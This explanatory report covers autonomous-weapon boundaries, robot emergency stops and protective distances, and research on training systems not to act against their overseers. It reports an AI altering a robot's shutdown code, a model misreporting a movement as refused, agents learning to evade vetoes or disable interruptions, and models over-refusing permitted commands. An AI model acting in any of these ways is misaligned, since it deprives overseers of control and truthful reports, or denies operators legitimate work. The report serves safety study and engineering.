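A Swedish test in January 2026 had more human supervision. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A person pressed the start button, and a pilot with a working link stood by but did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

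Unlike the crew near Bakhmut, the pilot had a veto, and the organisers could keep people away from the target on a test range. The test was therefore good evidence that a small drone can choose a target without help, but weak evidence that a map would protect friendly soldiers in battle.

The technology company Scaleout supplied the drone's AI, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes it as part of a winter demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how this kind of drone locates its targets, but it names a different aircraft from the one in the press reports, so some details may differ.

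The software recognises a type of vehicle, looks up that type's real size and calculates the distance from the vehicle's apparent size in the image. A single estimate was off by 0.5% to 5%. Combining many estimates reduced the error to one or two metres. If the percentages refer to distance, a 5% error at 400 metres is 20 metres, so a vehicle just outside the attack area could at first seem to be inside it. Waiting for the combined estimate would avoid this.

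Misidentification could cause a much larger error. If the software mistook a 5-metre pickup truck for a 12-metre missile launcher, it would calculate the truck's distance as 2.4 times the true figure. A friendly truck 200 metres ahead would appear to be 480 metres away, perhaps well inside the attack area. If the truck were parked, its calculated position would move towards the drone as the drone approached, so checking for this movement could expose the mistake.

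The boundary also has to apply throughout the attack. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position, searches again and resumes the chase. It can also switch to a higher-ranked object that comes into view. Scaleout's description of these steps includes no boundary check. If the software checked the map only when it first chose a target, a vehicle that drove out of the attack area could lead the drone towards the people the boundary was meant to protect.

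### Time and area in the US directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot keep to its intended time and area to end the engagement or get input from an operator. The Swedish drone had a pilot who could provide that input, but drones like those near Bakhmut could comply only by ending the engagement.

The clause sets no maximum size or duration, so a commander could choose a large area and several hours. It also does not require anyone to check that the area is free of friendly troops. If a friendly soldier walked in and a drone attacked them, the drone could still be within its time and area limits. The boundary would not have prevented the attack, although the directive elsewhere requires designers to make such unintended engagements less likely.

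A weapon can also obey the clause only if its position estimate is correct. False satellite signals could cause it to attack outside the area without its software registering a violation. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to work against adaptive adversaries and by asking for suitable anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. These requirements would give testers good reason to shift a weapon's apparent position during a trial and see whether it disarms.

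The directive does not cover mines. This exemption could matter for drones that land beside a road and wait for a target, as some Russian drones do. If the Pentagon classified such a drone as a mine, the clause on time and area would not apply to it, even though friendly troops are more likely to move into the area the longer the drone waits.

### The UN conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and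 Russia.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

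The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal force open. They therefore set no limit on how large an attack area may be, how long it may stay active or who may be inside it. Because the process runs by consensus, any party can block such a limit later. Løvold, who supports a treaty, regards the result as a victory for Russia and the United States. Others could see some value in keeping both countries in the talks, since rules that neither accepted would not bind two of the largest military powers.

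The failure probably matters less to a weapon's crew than to civilians. An army has a strong reason to keep its soldiers out of its attack areas and can order this without a treaty, whereas civilians inside an area may have nobody on the launching side trying to protect them. A treaty limit on duration would still help soldiers by shortening the time when they could walk into an active area by mistake.

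Before the conference, a group of government experts drafted a report that covered human control before and during a weapon's use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz called it a good start but argued that it failed to address weapons operating where nobody can observe them. The drones near Bakhmut were an example, since their crew could not see who was in the area until the attack was over.

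## Protective distances and emergency stops

People who work beside a robot move around, so the space it must keep clear has to move with them, unlike the fixed area a geofence protects. The main international standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots in part 1 and the cells and applications that companies build around them in part 2. The 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Designers can keep people away from a moving robot, or they can control its speed or the force of any contact so that people can come close.

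### Fences and force limits

A fence keeps people beyond the robot's reach, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. This setup suits robots too fast and heavy to touch a person safely, but it protects only people who stay outside or enter through the gate. The die-casting operator who died in Michigan in 1984 had probably entered another way.

People have to do some work inside the fence with the power on, such as teaching a robot a new movement. The robot's speed is then usually limited to 250 millimetres per second, and the person holds an *enabling device*, a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. The switch is designed to stop the robot if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

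*Power and force limiting* permits contact but restricts its force. ISO/TS 15066 set separate limits for clamping, when a robot presses someone against a fixed object, and for a brief impact from which the person can recoil. For the chest, the clamping limit was 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and the impact limit was twice that. For the face, the clamping limit was 65 newtons, with no higher limit for impacts.

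A simple model of an impact treats the body as a spring:

*maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m)*

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m* combines the masses of the robot's moving parts and the body: 1 ÷ *m* = 1 ÷ *robot mass* + 1 ÷ *body mass*. If the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and the torso has a mass of 40 kilograms, a robot with 10 kilograms of moving parts can hit the chest at up to 0.63 metres per second without exceeding 280 newtons. With 40 kilograms of moving parts, the limit falls to 0.40 metres per second.

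These limits apply to blunt surfaces. A robot holding a knife can injure someone with far less force, so designers also have to consider pressure and what the robot is carrying. But weak motors and light arms have an advantage over most other safeguards, because they limit the force a robot can exert on an overseer whatever the cause, even if it has been hijacked.

### The protective distance

With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot and the person share a space without touching. Sensors measure the gap between them, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The *protective distance* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact:

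*S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z*

The person moves at speed *v_h* and the robot at speed *v_r*. *T_r* is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake, and *T_s* is the time it then needs to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3.

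| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v_h × (T_r + T_s)* | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| *v_r × T_r* | The robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m |
| *B* | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C* | Intrusion: how far a hand or arm can get before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Z* | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
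| *S* | Protective distance | 1.19 m |

More than half of the protective distance allows for the person, who keeps walking while the robot stops. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance, because a slower robot stops sooner and gives the person less time to approach. At half the speed, with the same braking, the distance falls to 0.79 metres.

The standard walking speed for these calculations is 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need a gap of 1.75 metres. A robot may take longer to brake when it carries a heavy load, so designers should measure its stopping time with the heaviest load it will carry. They must measure the gap from the nearest part of the robot, including any tool or object that sticks out.

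### Cutting the power

Speed and separation monitoring triggers a *protective stop* automatically. An *emergency stop* lets a person halt the machine when something has gone wrong, usually by pressing a red button. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that safety standards treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes three seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres in that time.

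The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens to the motors' power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit cuts it immediately, and brakes or friction stop the machine |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine stops under control, and then the circuit cuts it |
| 2 | It stays on after the stop, so the machine can hold its position |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a fault in the controller could start them again. Designers can use category 2 for a protective stop if a separate safety function checks that the machine stays still.

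In a typical category 0 circuit, the button opens two *contactors*, which are heavy switches in the motors' power supply. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the circuit checks both for faults. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite a company reference design with a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation.

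The AI model should remain outside the emergency-stop circuit. A language model was able to change the shutdown code of Palisade Research's robot dog only because the shutdown button worked through software the model could access. Ordinary faults are a more common reason to keep the two separate, since a frozen program cannot process a stop request. A safety controller can contain software if that software meets the same conditions as a runtime monitor.

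Engineers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA tested what happens when a language model enforces safety distances itself. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four language models rules for controlling a humanoid robot. The robot could move at no more than 30% of its top speed when a person was less than 1 metre away, and it had to stop when the person was less than half a metre away. Other rules covered the camera, battery and workspace. Each model received 1,000 commands in ten text sessions with artificial sensor readings.

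Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule once, Claude Haiku 4.5 5 times, GPT-4o-mini 55 times, and Qwen3 8B, a small open model, 207 times. In one case, with a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini moved the robot forward at 50% speed but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the command. An operator who read only the reply would have thought the robot was standing still.

These are small, older models. The better ones rarely broke a rule but were often too cautious, refusing to move when the rules permitted slow movement. A larger local model, Qwen3 30B, avoided violations in simulation by refusing 62% of commands. In an early run, Gemini called the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive. Refusing harmless orders does not injure anyone directly, but it gives operators a reason to switch the rules off.

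Three of the violations happened because the sensor reading was acceptable but the true distance was too short. The models had applied the thresholds exactly, without adding a margin for measurement error like *Z* in the formula. The thresholds were also too short. Even at 0.3 metres per second, the robot in the worked example would need a gap of about 0.65 metres, so a model that followed the rule and stopped it at half a metre would stop it too late.

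Speed is a larger obstacle. In the next table, the reaction time in the worked example is the median time Bajrami and colleagues measured for each command with full conversation histories.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the worked example | 0.1 s | 1.2 m |
| Qwen3 8B on a local computer | 1.3 s | 4.2 m |
| GPT-4o-mini over the internet | 4.4 s | 12.4 m |
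| Gemini 2.5 Flash over the internet | 5.9 s | 16.3 m |

A careful designer would have to plan for slow replies as well as typical ones. One in twenty GPT-4o-mini commands took 13 seconds or more, which would require a protective distance of almost 35 metres. Each command included several sensor queries, so a model that only watched for people could be faster. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple, predictable monitors should enforce the hard limits. They think language models are better suited to judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

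### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a wheeled robot leaves it upright, but a walking humanoid falls over because its motors have to keep adjusting its balance. Ordinary machine safety is based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe, which is not true of a balancing robot. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*.

The protective distance does not account for a fall. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples forward, its head can land about 1.7 metres from its feet, and its outstretched arms can reach further. Someone standing 1.19 metres away would be safe from the robot as it walked, but it could still fall on them. A four-legged robot is lower to the ground, but it could still slide down a staircase onto someone below.

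A humanoid therefore needs to stop while its motors stay on. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A *light curtain*, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. When something broke a beam or someone pressed the emergency stop, an external certified safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. However, the software that received the command and kept the robot balanced ran on the robot's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating.

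The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and processing and normal wireless transmission add up to about 110 more. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, but this assumes normal wireless delay. If the link uses the full 192 milliseconds that its settings allow, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

For a fixed light curtain, ISO 13855 uses a simpler formula that covers only the person's approach and an allowance for reaching through the beams. A person walks 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and about 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. The humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues limit its speed and where it may walk.

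The stopping time varies because the robot may be in the middle of a step. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place first, and freezing mid-step could make it fall. An abrupt stop can therefore be more dangerous than a gradual one, which is rarely true of a factory arm.

In twelve trials, Ding and colleagues cut communication with the robot by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting cables or antennas, or stopping the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This result is encouraging but falls far short of what certification requires. A robot that fell in one out of ten such stops would still have about a 28% chance of completing twelve trials without a fall.

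The robot also has to keep balancing after it stops. A failed sensor or a software fault could make it fall minutes later, when a technician has walked up to it. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for two contactors, but no comparable figure exists for the G1's balancing software. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop with category 1. But if the motors stay on while the robot stands, the stop looks more like category 2, which the standards do not accept for an emergency stop. A humanoid could meet category 1 by kneeling or sitting down before the circuit cut its power.

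Agility Robotics has changed the emergency stop system of its humanoid robot, Digit, several times. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but communication problems with it could make the robot fall. It later put a safety controller on board, separate from the main control system, and added category 1 stops. Moving the controller onto the robot removed this cause of falls, but an overseer's remote order still has to reach the robot.

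In August 2026, Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids, although ISO had begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. Existing standards cover the light curtain and the safety controller well, but they do not establish how a legged robot should reach a safe standstill or how reliably it must stay there. The EU AI Act requires a way to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state for a robot in mid-step.

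Until a standard exists, the safest option is to keep people farther away than a humanoid can walk and fall after a stop order. That defeats much of the purpose of buying a humanoid, which is to have it work in spaces built for people.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and certified sensors

AI companies have begun to build detection of people into the models that run robots. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. It also reports that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on Human Proximity, a benchmark for detecting people.

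In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a model that detects when someone comes too close and calls a safety tool to stop the robot. Parada calls this "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". Those standards require both the function and evidence of how rarely it fails. A higher benchmark score shows that one model detects people better than another, but a safety engineer needs to know how many hours a robot can run, on average, before it fails to detect someone.

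Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which discusses the older Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes models that stop work when people enter their operating area, but warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The warning predates Gemini Robotics ER 2, so it does not establish whether the newer model is safety-rated. The newer model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

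The warning therefore still applies in substance. An employer who relied on ER 2 alone to keep a humanoid from hitting a worker would be using it in a way Google prohibits. For a related model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends several layers of protection and excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body movement from its evaluation. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced a further model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and presented it as improving safety. Better performance would make accidents less likely but would not amount to a safety rating.

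Timing matters as much as recognition. In a separate test, ER 2 had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. If it detected a person 0.96 seconds late, the protective distance in the worked example would grow from 1.19 to about 3.7 metres. Its timing for people could be better or worse, so a designer would have to measure it on the actual robot.

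A certified light curtain is much less capable than a camera with a good model in most other respects. It cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box, and it detects only what crosses its beams, so it can miss someone already inside the guarded area. The camera could spot that person, follow their movements and slow the robot before they came close. But it might miss someone who was crouching, partly hidden or wearing unusual clothing, and engineers cannot list every such case in advance.

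A light curtain's advantage over a learned detector is that engineers know how it fails. Its electronics check themselves and trigger a stop when they detect a fault. Robot safety functions have often had to meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss to demonstrate this for a learned detector by testing alone. That is equivalent to running 100 robots day and night for more than three years, and an update to the model could require repeating the test.

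An installation can be unsafe even if its light curtain is certified. If the curtain is too close to the machine, a person who crosses it can reach the machine before it stops, even when the curtain works perfectly. People can also climb around it.

A learned detector and a certified sensor can work together if the detector can only add caution. The detector could slow the robot or trigger extra stops, while the certified sensor could still stop the robot whatever the detector found. Ding and colleagues use this arrangement in their cell, where the humanoid has its own laser-based obstacle detection but the safety case does not rely on it. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* similarly argues for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, neither of which depends on the AI being right.

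The standards allow some collaborative robots to resume automatically after a protective stop, but never after an emergency stop. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a person has to acknowledge every stop before the robot can move again. ER 2 resumes automatically once it detects that the area is clear. If its sensors lost track of a technician kneeling behind a crate, that one error could both end the stop and send the robot towards the technician.

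### Who can reach the button

Somebody has to reach the patrol robot's wall button to stop the robot. Suppose the robot is malfunctioning 1 metre from the button and the operator is 8 metres from it. The operator would have to walk for 5 seconds and would end up inside the 1.19-metre protective distance. Buttons at both ends of the corridor and another at the desk would be safer, because the operator could usually reach one without approaching the robot. Several buttons would also be harder for a robot to block, by accident or otherwise.

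Many mobile robots have an emergency stop button on their bodies. This needs no radio link, but the overseer has to come within reach of the robot's arms to press it. A portable wireless stop lets the overseer stand farther away but depends on the control link, so it needs a heartbeat signal and a light or display that shows whether it is active.

Emergency-stop buttons stay pressed until someone resets them, usually by twisting or pulling. A robot with dexterous hands could in principle do this, much as the arm in Sun and Zhang's experiments pressed a confirmation key. Putting the reset control behind a door or requiring a key keeps the decision to reset with people.

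Even a stop button that everyone can reach may go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button nearby was working, and anyone could press it without permission. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing it, although some tried to help. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

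Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. In cases of physical harm where someone could in principle have stopped the system, they mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because they depend on which incidents people reported and how the models classified them. But they suggest that for robots, fitting a stop that works is often still the first problem.

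Pressing an emergency stop button unnecessarily can also hurt people. Perez notes that a sudden stop can injure riders on an escalator, and the danger is greater beside a humanoid robot that falls when its power goes off. A cleaner who sees a robot behaving strangely cannot be expected to know whether the button makes it stand still, kneel or collapse. If it would collapse, the button needs to be out of range of the fall, with a sign telling people to stand clear.

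## Training systems not to act against their overseers

Fences, stop circuits and runtime monitors restrict what a machine can do, but they don't change what it is rewarded for. If the machine would still gain by getting round them, its designers have to hope they blocked every route. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score or train a system so that it gains nothing by acting against its overseer. Most of that work is mathematics and small simulations. The safety training that companies give robot models mostly aims instead to make them recognise hazards and follow written rules.

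### Penalties and what they leave behind

The drone in the earlier calculation averaged 7 of the 10 points available per missile site by obeying vetoes. Suppose its trainers deduct 100 points for harming the operator and another 100 for hitting the tower. Either attack would now lose the drone far more points than it gained. But the drone can also lose the signal by flying behind a hill, with a deduction of only 0.5 points for time and fuel. No veto reaches it there, so it scores 9.5.

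The trainers can add flying behind hills to the list of forbidden acts. But the drone still gains 3 points per site by avoiding vetoes, so any unlisted method that loses it fewer than 3 points scores better than obeying. It could turn its antenna away from the station, or approach so fast that the veto comes too late. Each new penalty lowers the score for one method but doesn't reduce the 3 points the drone can gain by avoiding vetoes another way.

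Later entries on the list are also harder to enforce. A missile strike on a tower is easy to spot, but a deliberate loss of signal is not, because drones also fly behind hills for good reasons, such as hiding from radar. If the trainers recognise a deliberate loss of signal only 2% of the time, a 100-point penalty lowers the drone's score by an average of 2 points, to 7.5, which is still higher than 7. Penalising every loss of signal would solve that problem, but it would also teach the drone to stay high and in plain view of enemy gunners.

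A better rule would award no points for a site destroyed while the link is down. Flying behind the hill would then score −0.5, and the rule would cover towers, relays and cables without naming them. An enemy with a jammer could still hold the drone's score at zero, and the drone could gain points by falsifying its record of the link. The rule also protects the link better than the operator, because automatic heartbeats would continue after the operator's death.

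### Paying for obeyed vetoes

The trainers could instead reward the drone whenever it obeys a veto, as Armstrong proposed in 2010. The table shows the average score per site for different rewards, if the drone still loses 1 point for provoking a veto.

| Payment for an obeyed veto | Obey | Fly behind the hill | Provoke a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9.5 | −1 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
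| 12 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 11 |

A reward of 10 points makes obedience the drone's best choice. At 8 points the drone still chooses the hill, and at 12 it starts to provoke vetoes. With these numbers, any reward between about 8.3 and 11.4 works, but the range depends on how many points the drone loses for evasion and provocation. If it loses only 0.1 points for each, the reward has to be between about 9.7 and 10.1.

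Real targets also differ in value, so the points a drone receives for a veto have to match what it would have earned from each target. With a flat 10 points per veto, the drone earns 24 points from a headquarters worth 30 if it obeys and 29.5 if it hides. It earns 4.4 points from a truck worth 2 if it obeys and 9 if it provokes a veto. Designers can calculate the right amount for each target when the score is an explicit number in a program, but a language model has no such number for them to read.

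Even a perfectly matched reward only makes the drone indifferent. If its receiver fails, it scores 10 per site whether or not the receiver is repaired, so it wouldn't give up even a tenth of a point for the repair. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in their mathematical model, where the system had no incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism working or to build one into machines it made.

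Compensating the drone for vetoed strikes also prevents it from learning from the vetoes. It receives the same reward for a vetoed strike on a friendly battery as for destroying an enemy one, so training does not discourage it from proposing strikes on friendly batteries. Preventing those strikes then depends on the operator catching every mistake.

### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its overseer even if it has no representation of one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside. Because this cuts its outdoor trips short, the robot may learn to stay indoors. A system is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't teach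 it to avoid or seek further interruptions.

Whether the robot learns this depends on a detail of its learning rule. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the targets are:

*Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)*

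*Q-learning: r + the largest Q(s′, a) over all actions a*

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation and *a′* is the action the robot takes next. Sarsa learns from the action the robot actually takes, while Q-learning learns as if the robot will take the best action available.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box outdoors and 7 for sorting indoors, but a person interrupts half of its outdoor trips, which then earn nothing. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to go back inside. For Sarsa, the next action outdoors is "fetch" half the time and "go inside" the other half, so the estimated value of going out settles at 5, which is less than 7, and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the best outdoor action each time, whatever the person made the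 robot do, so its estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps going out.

The Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 points when it could earn 7. It gives up reward because its estimates leave out the interruptions, as the designers want. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot still gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task. Sarsa isn't, but it can be made so with a small change to its update, which then uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

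This depends on how the software records the interruption. If someone picks the robot up and the log shows only that a trip outside ended at the charger, Q-learning will also lower the value it assigns to the trip. The method also discards useful information, much as compensation does. An operator who stops a robot just before it hits a colleague would want it to learn from that. The designers would have to teach this separately, for example with a penalty for coming too close to people.

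Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds made of square tiles. In one of them, an agent has to pass through a particular tile to reach its goal. Each time it enters the tile, it has a 50% chance of getting stuck there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables these interruptions, but reaching it requires a short detour. An agent called A2C, which learns from its own actions as Sarsa does, learned to press the button first. Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, went straight to the goal without pressing the button.

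A2C's behaviour is a clear example of link-directed action, and it came from an ordinary reward and a learning rule, with no reasoning about shutdown. However, the test environment contained no person, and the agent could do little except move between tiles. Rainbow's good result is also weak evidence about how a system that plans ahead would behave. A planner with an accurate model of the tile and the button could work out that pressing the button earns more reward, whichever rule had trained it.

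### Uncertainty about the goal

In the *off-switch game*, published by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in 2017, the robot has a reason to want its overseer's opinion. The robot is considering an action of value *u* to the person it works for, but is unsure what *u* is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *u* and chooses well allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *u* or 0:

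*E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)*

The left side can never be smaller than the right, so the robot never loses by leaving the switch alone. If it believes that *u* could be either positive or negative, it strictly gains by doing so. Thorstad's argument that a request to stop is a credible signal uses much the same idea.

The result weakens when the operator makes mistakes. Suppose a drone sees a battery worth 10 points if it is an enemy's and −20 if it is friendly. The operator sometimes makes the wrong decision, in either direction.

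| Chance that the battery is friendly | Fire at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Waiting is better if the operator errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% of the time |
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% of the time |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | Never better |

A very uncertain drone should wait even for a rather careless operator. At 99% certainty, it does better to ignore any operator who is wrong more than one time in fifty. At that level of certainty, a delay that loses it 0.5 points would also outweigh the most it could gain from waiting.

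The usual objection is that the game assumes a reliable person and a machine that is truly uncertain, and a real deployment may have neither. A defender can answer that a machine in this model ignores its overseer only when the overseer would make things worse, which is true if the machine's confidence is justified. But a drone that has mistaken a friendly truck for a missile launcher may be 99% certain, and its misplaced confidence removes its reason to wait when the operator's veto matters most.

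Hamilton's fictional drone would gain nothing from deferring to its operator in the game, because the operator's refusal gave it no information about its score. Its designers would have had to make the score depend on what the operator wanted and leave the drone uncertain about what that was. A small mathematical model can include a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Nobody writes such a list for a language model, so it is much less clear how to give one the right kind of uncertainty, or how to keep further training from removing it.

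### Rules for robot models

Companies that build robot models usually state a robot's limits in words and train the model to respect them. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works using the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. They used AI models to generate scenarios from US hospital injury reports and a list of robot limits inspired by industrial standards, then had people label the answers.

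| Part of the benchmark | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and judge whether an action makes it less likely | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the injury; the best score on the action was 74% |
| 287 short generated videos | Spot the danger and find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answer in 56% of videos |
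| 164 generated images, each with a rule | Point only to objects that the rule allows the robot to handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

A typical rule requires the robot to use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and forbids it from lifting anything heavier. The models were much better at describing a danger in text than at acting within a limit in a picture. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often needs a model that runs on board.

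Jindal and colleagues then tried to train a Gemini Robotics model to break fewer rules, using only 200 new pairs of images and rules. First they gave the model worked examples whose reasoning listed every object in the picture, marked each one as allowed or forbidden, and pointed to the allowed ones. Then they used reinforcement learning, penalizing the model whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the major models they compared it with, its reasoning was half as long, and its pointing was about as accurate as before.

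In one example, the rule was not to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking rope. The original model identified the hot section and wrote that it had to avoid touching it, but then pointed to it. The trained model sorted the objects first, then pointed to the metal clips and other cool items. Teaching the original model more about hot ropes would not have helped, because it had already identified the danger but did not apply this in its answer.

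The penalty worked here because people had drawn a box round every forbidden object, so the trainers could check each answer. Boxes can't mark behaviour such as arriving too fast for a veto to come in time. The training pairs also came from the same process as the test, so the test was probably easier for the trained model than a new kind of rule would have been. The rules cover weight, heat, grippers, work areas and similar matters, but not the person who can switch the robot off.

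PPO, the reinforcement learning method, learns from the model's own actions, as Sarsa and A2C do. This didn't matter for a model that was pointing at pictures, since nobody interrupted it. But if a company used PPO to train a moving robot while staff kept stopping it, the robot could learn to stay away from them, unless the company corrected for the interruptions.

### Refusing, and asking for help

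Google DeepMind released its next benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026 along with the planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada writes that it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls involving the model that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests whether the planner monitors the robot's surroundings. The dataset is public, according to gmagazine, so outsiders can run it on other models.

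Asking for help is the closest practical equivalent to waiting in the off-switch game, because it gives the overseer a chance to say no before the robot moves. But the benchmark tests whether the model asks when a task is unclear or unsafe. A robot could do that perfectly and still avoid a person coming to switch it off during a task it considered clear and safe.

Robot planners have been poor at declining instructions. In the *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark*, which contains 6,069 instructions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0%, and the robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 16.5%. Warnings in the prompt and worked examples raised ER 1.6's rate to as much as 93.6%. Neither remedy requires retraining, which helps anyone deploying an existing model. But a high abstention rate isn't enough by itself, because a robot that declined everything would reach 100%.

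Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested how an earlier group of language models responded to requests for a robot to do harmful things in homes and workplaces. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon University. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

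These were mostly failures to refuse a harmful order, so the danger would have come from whoever gave the order. But the wheelchair case is also relevant to overseers, because someone who relies on a home robot for care may be the only person in the house who can stop it, and without the wheelchair they might not reach the stop button. A model that misses this and approves the request could leave the overseer unable to stop the robot, even if the model had no reason to want that.

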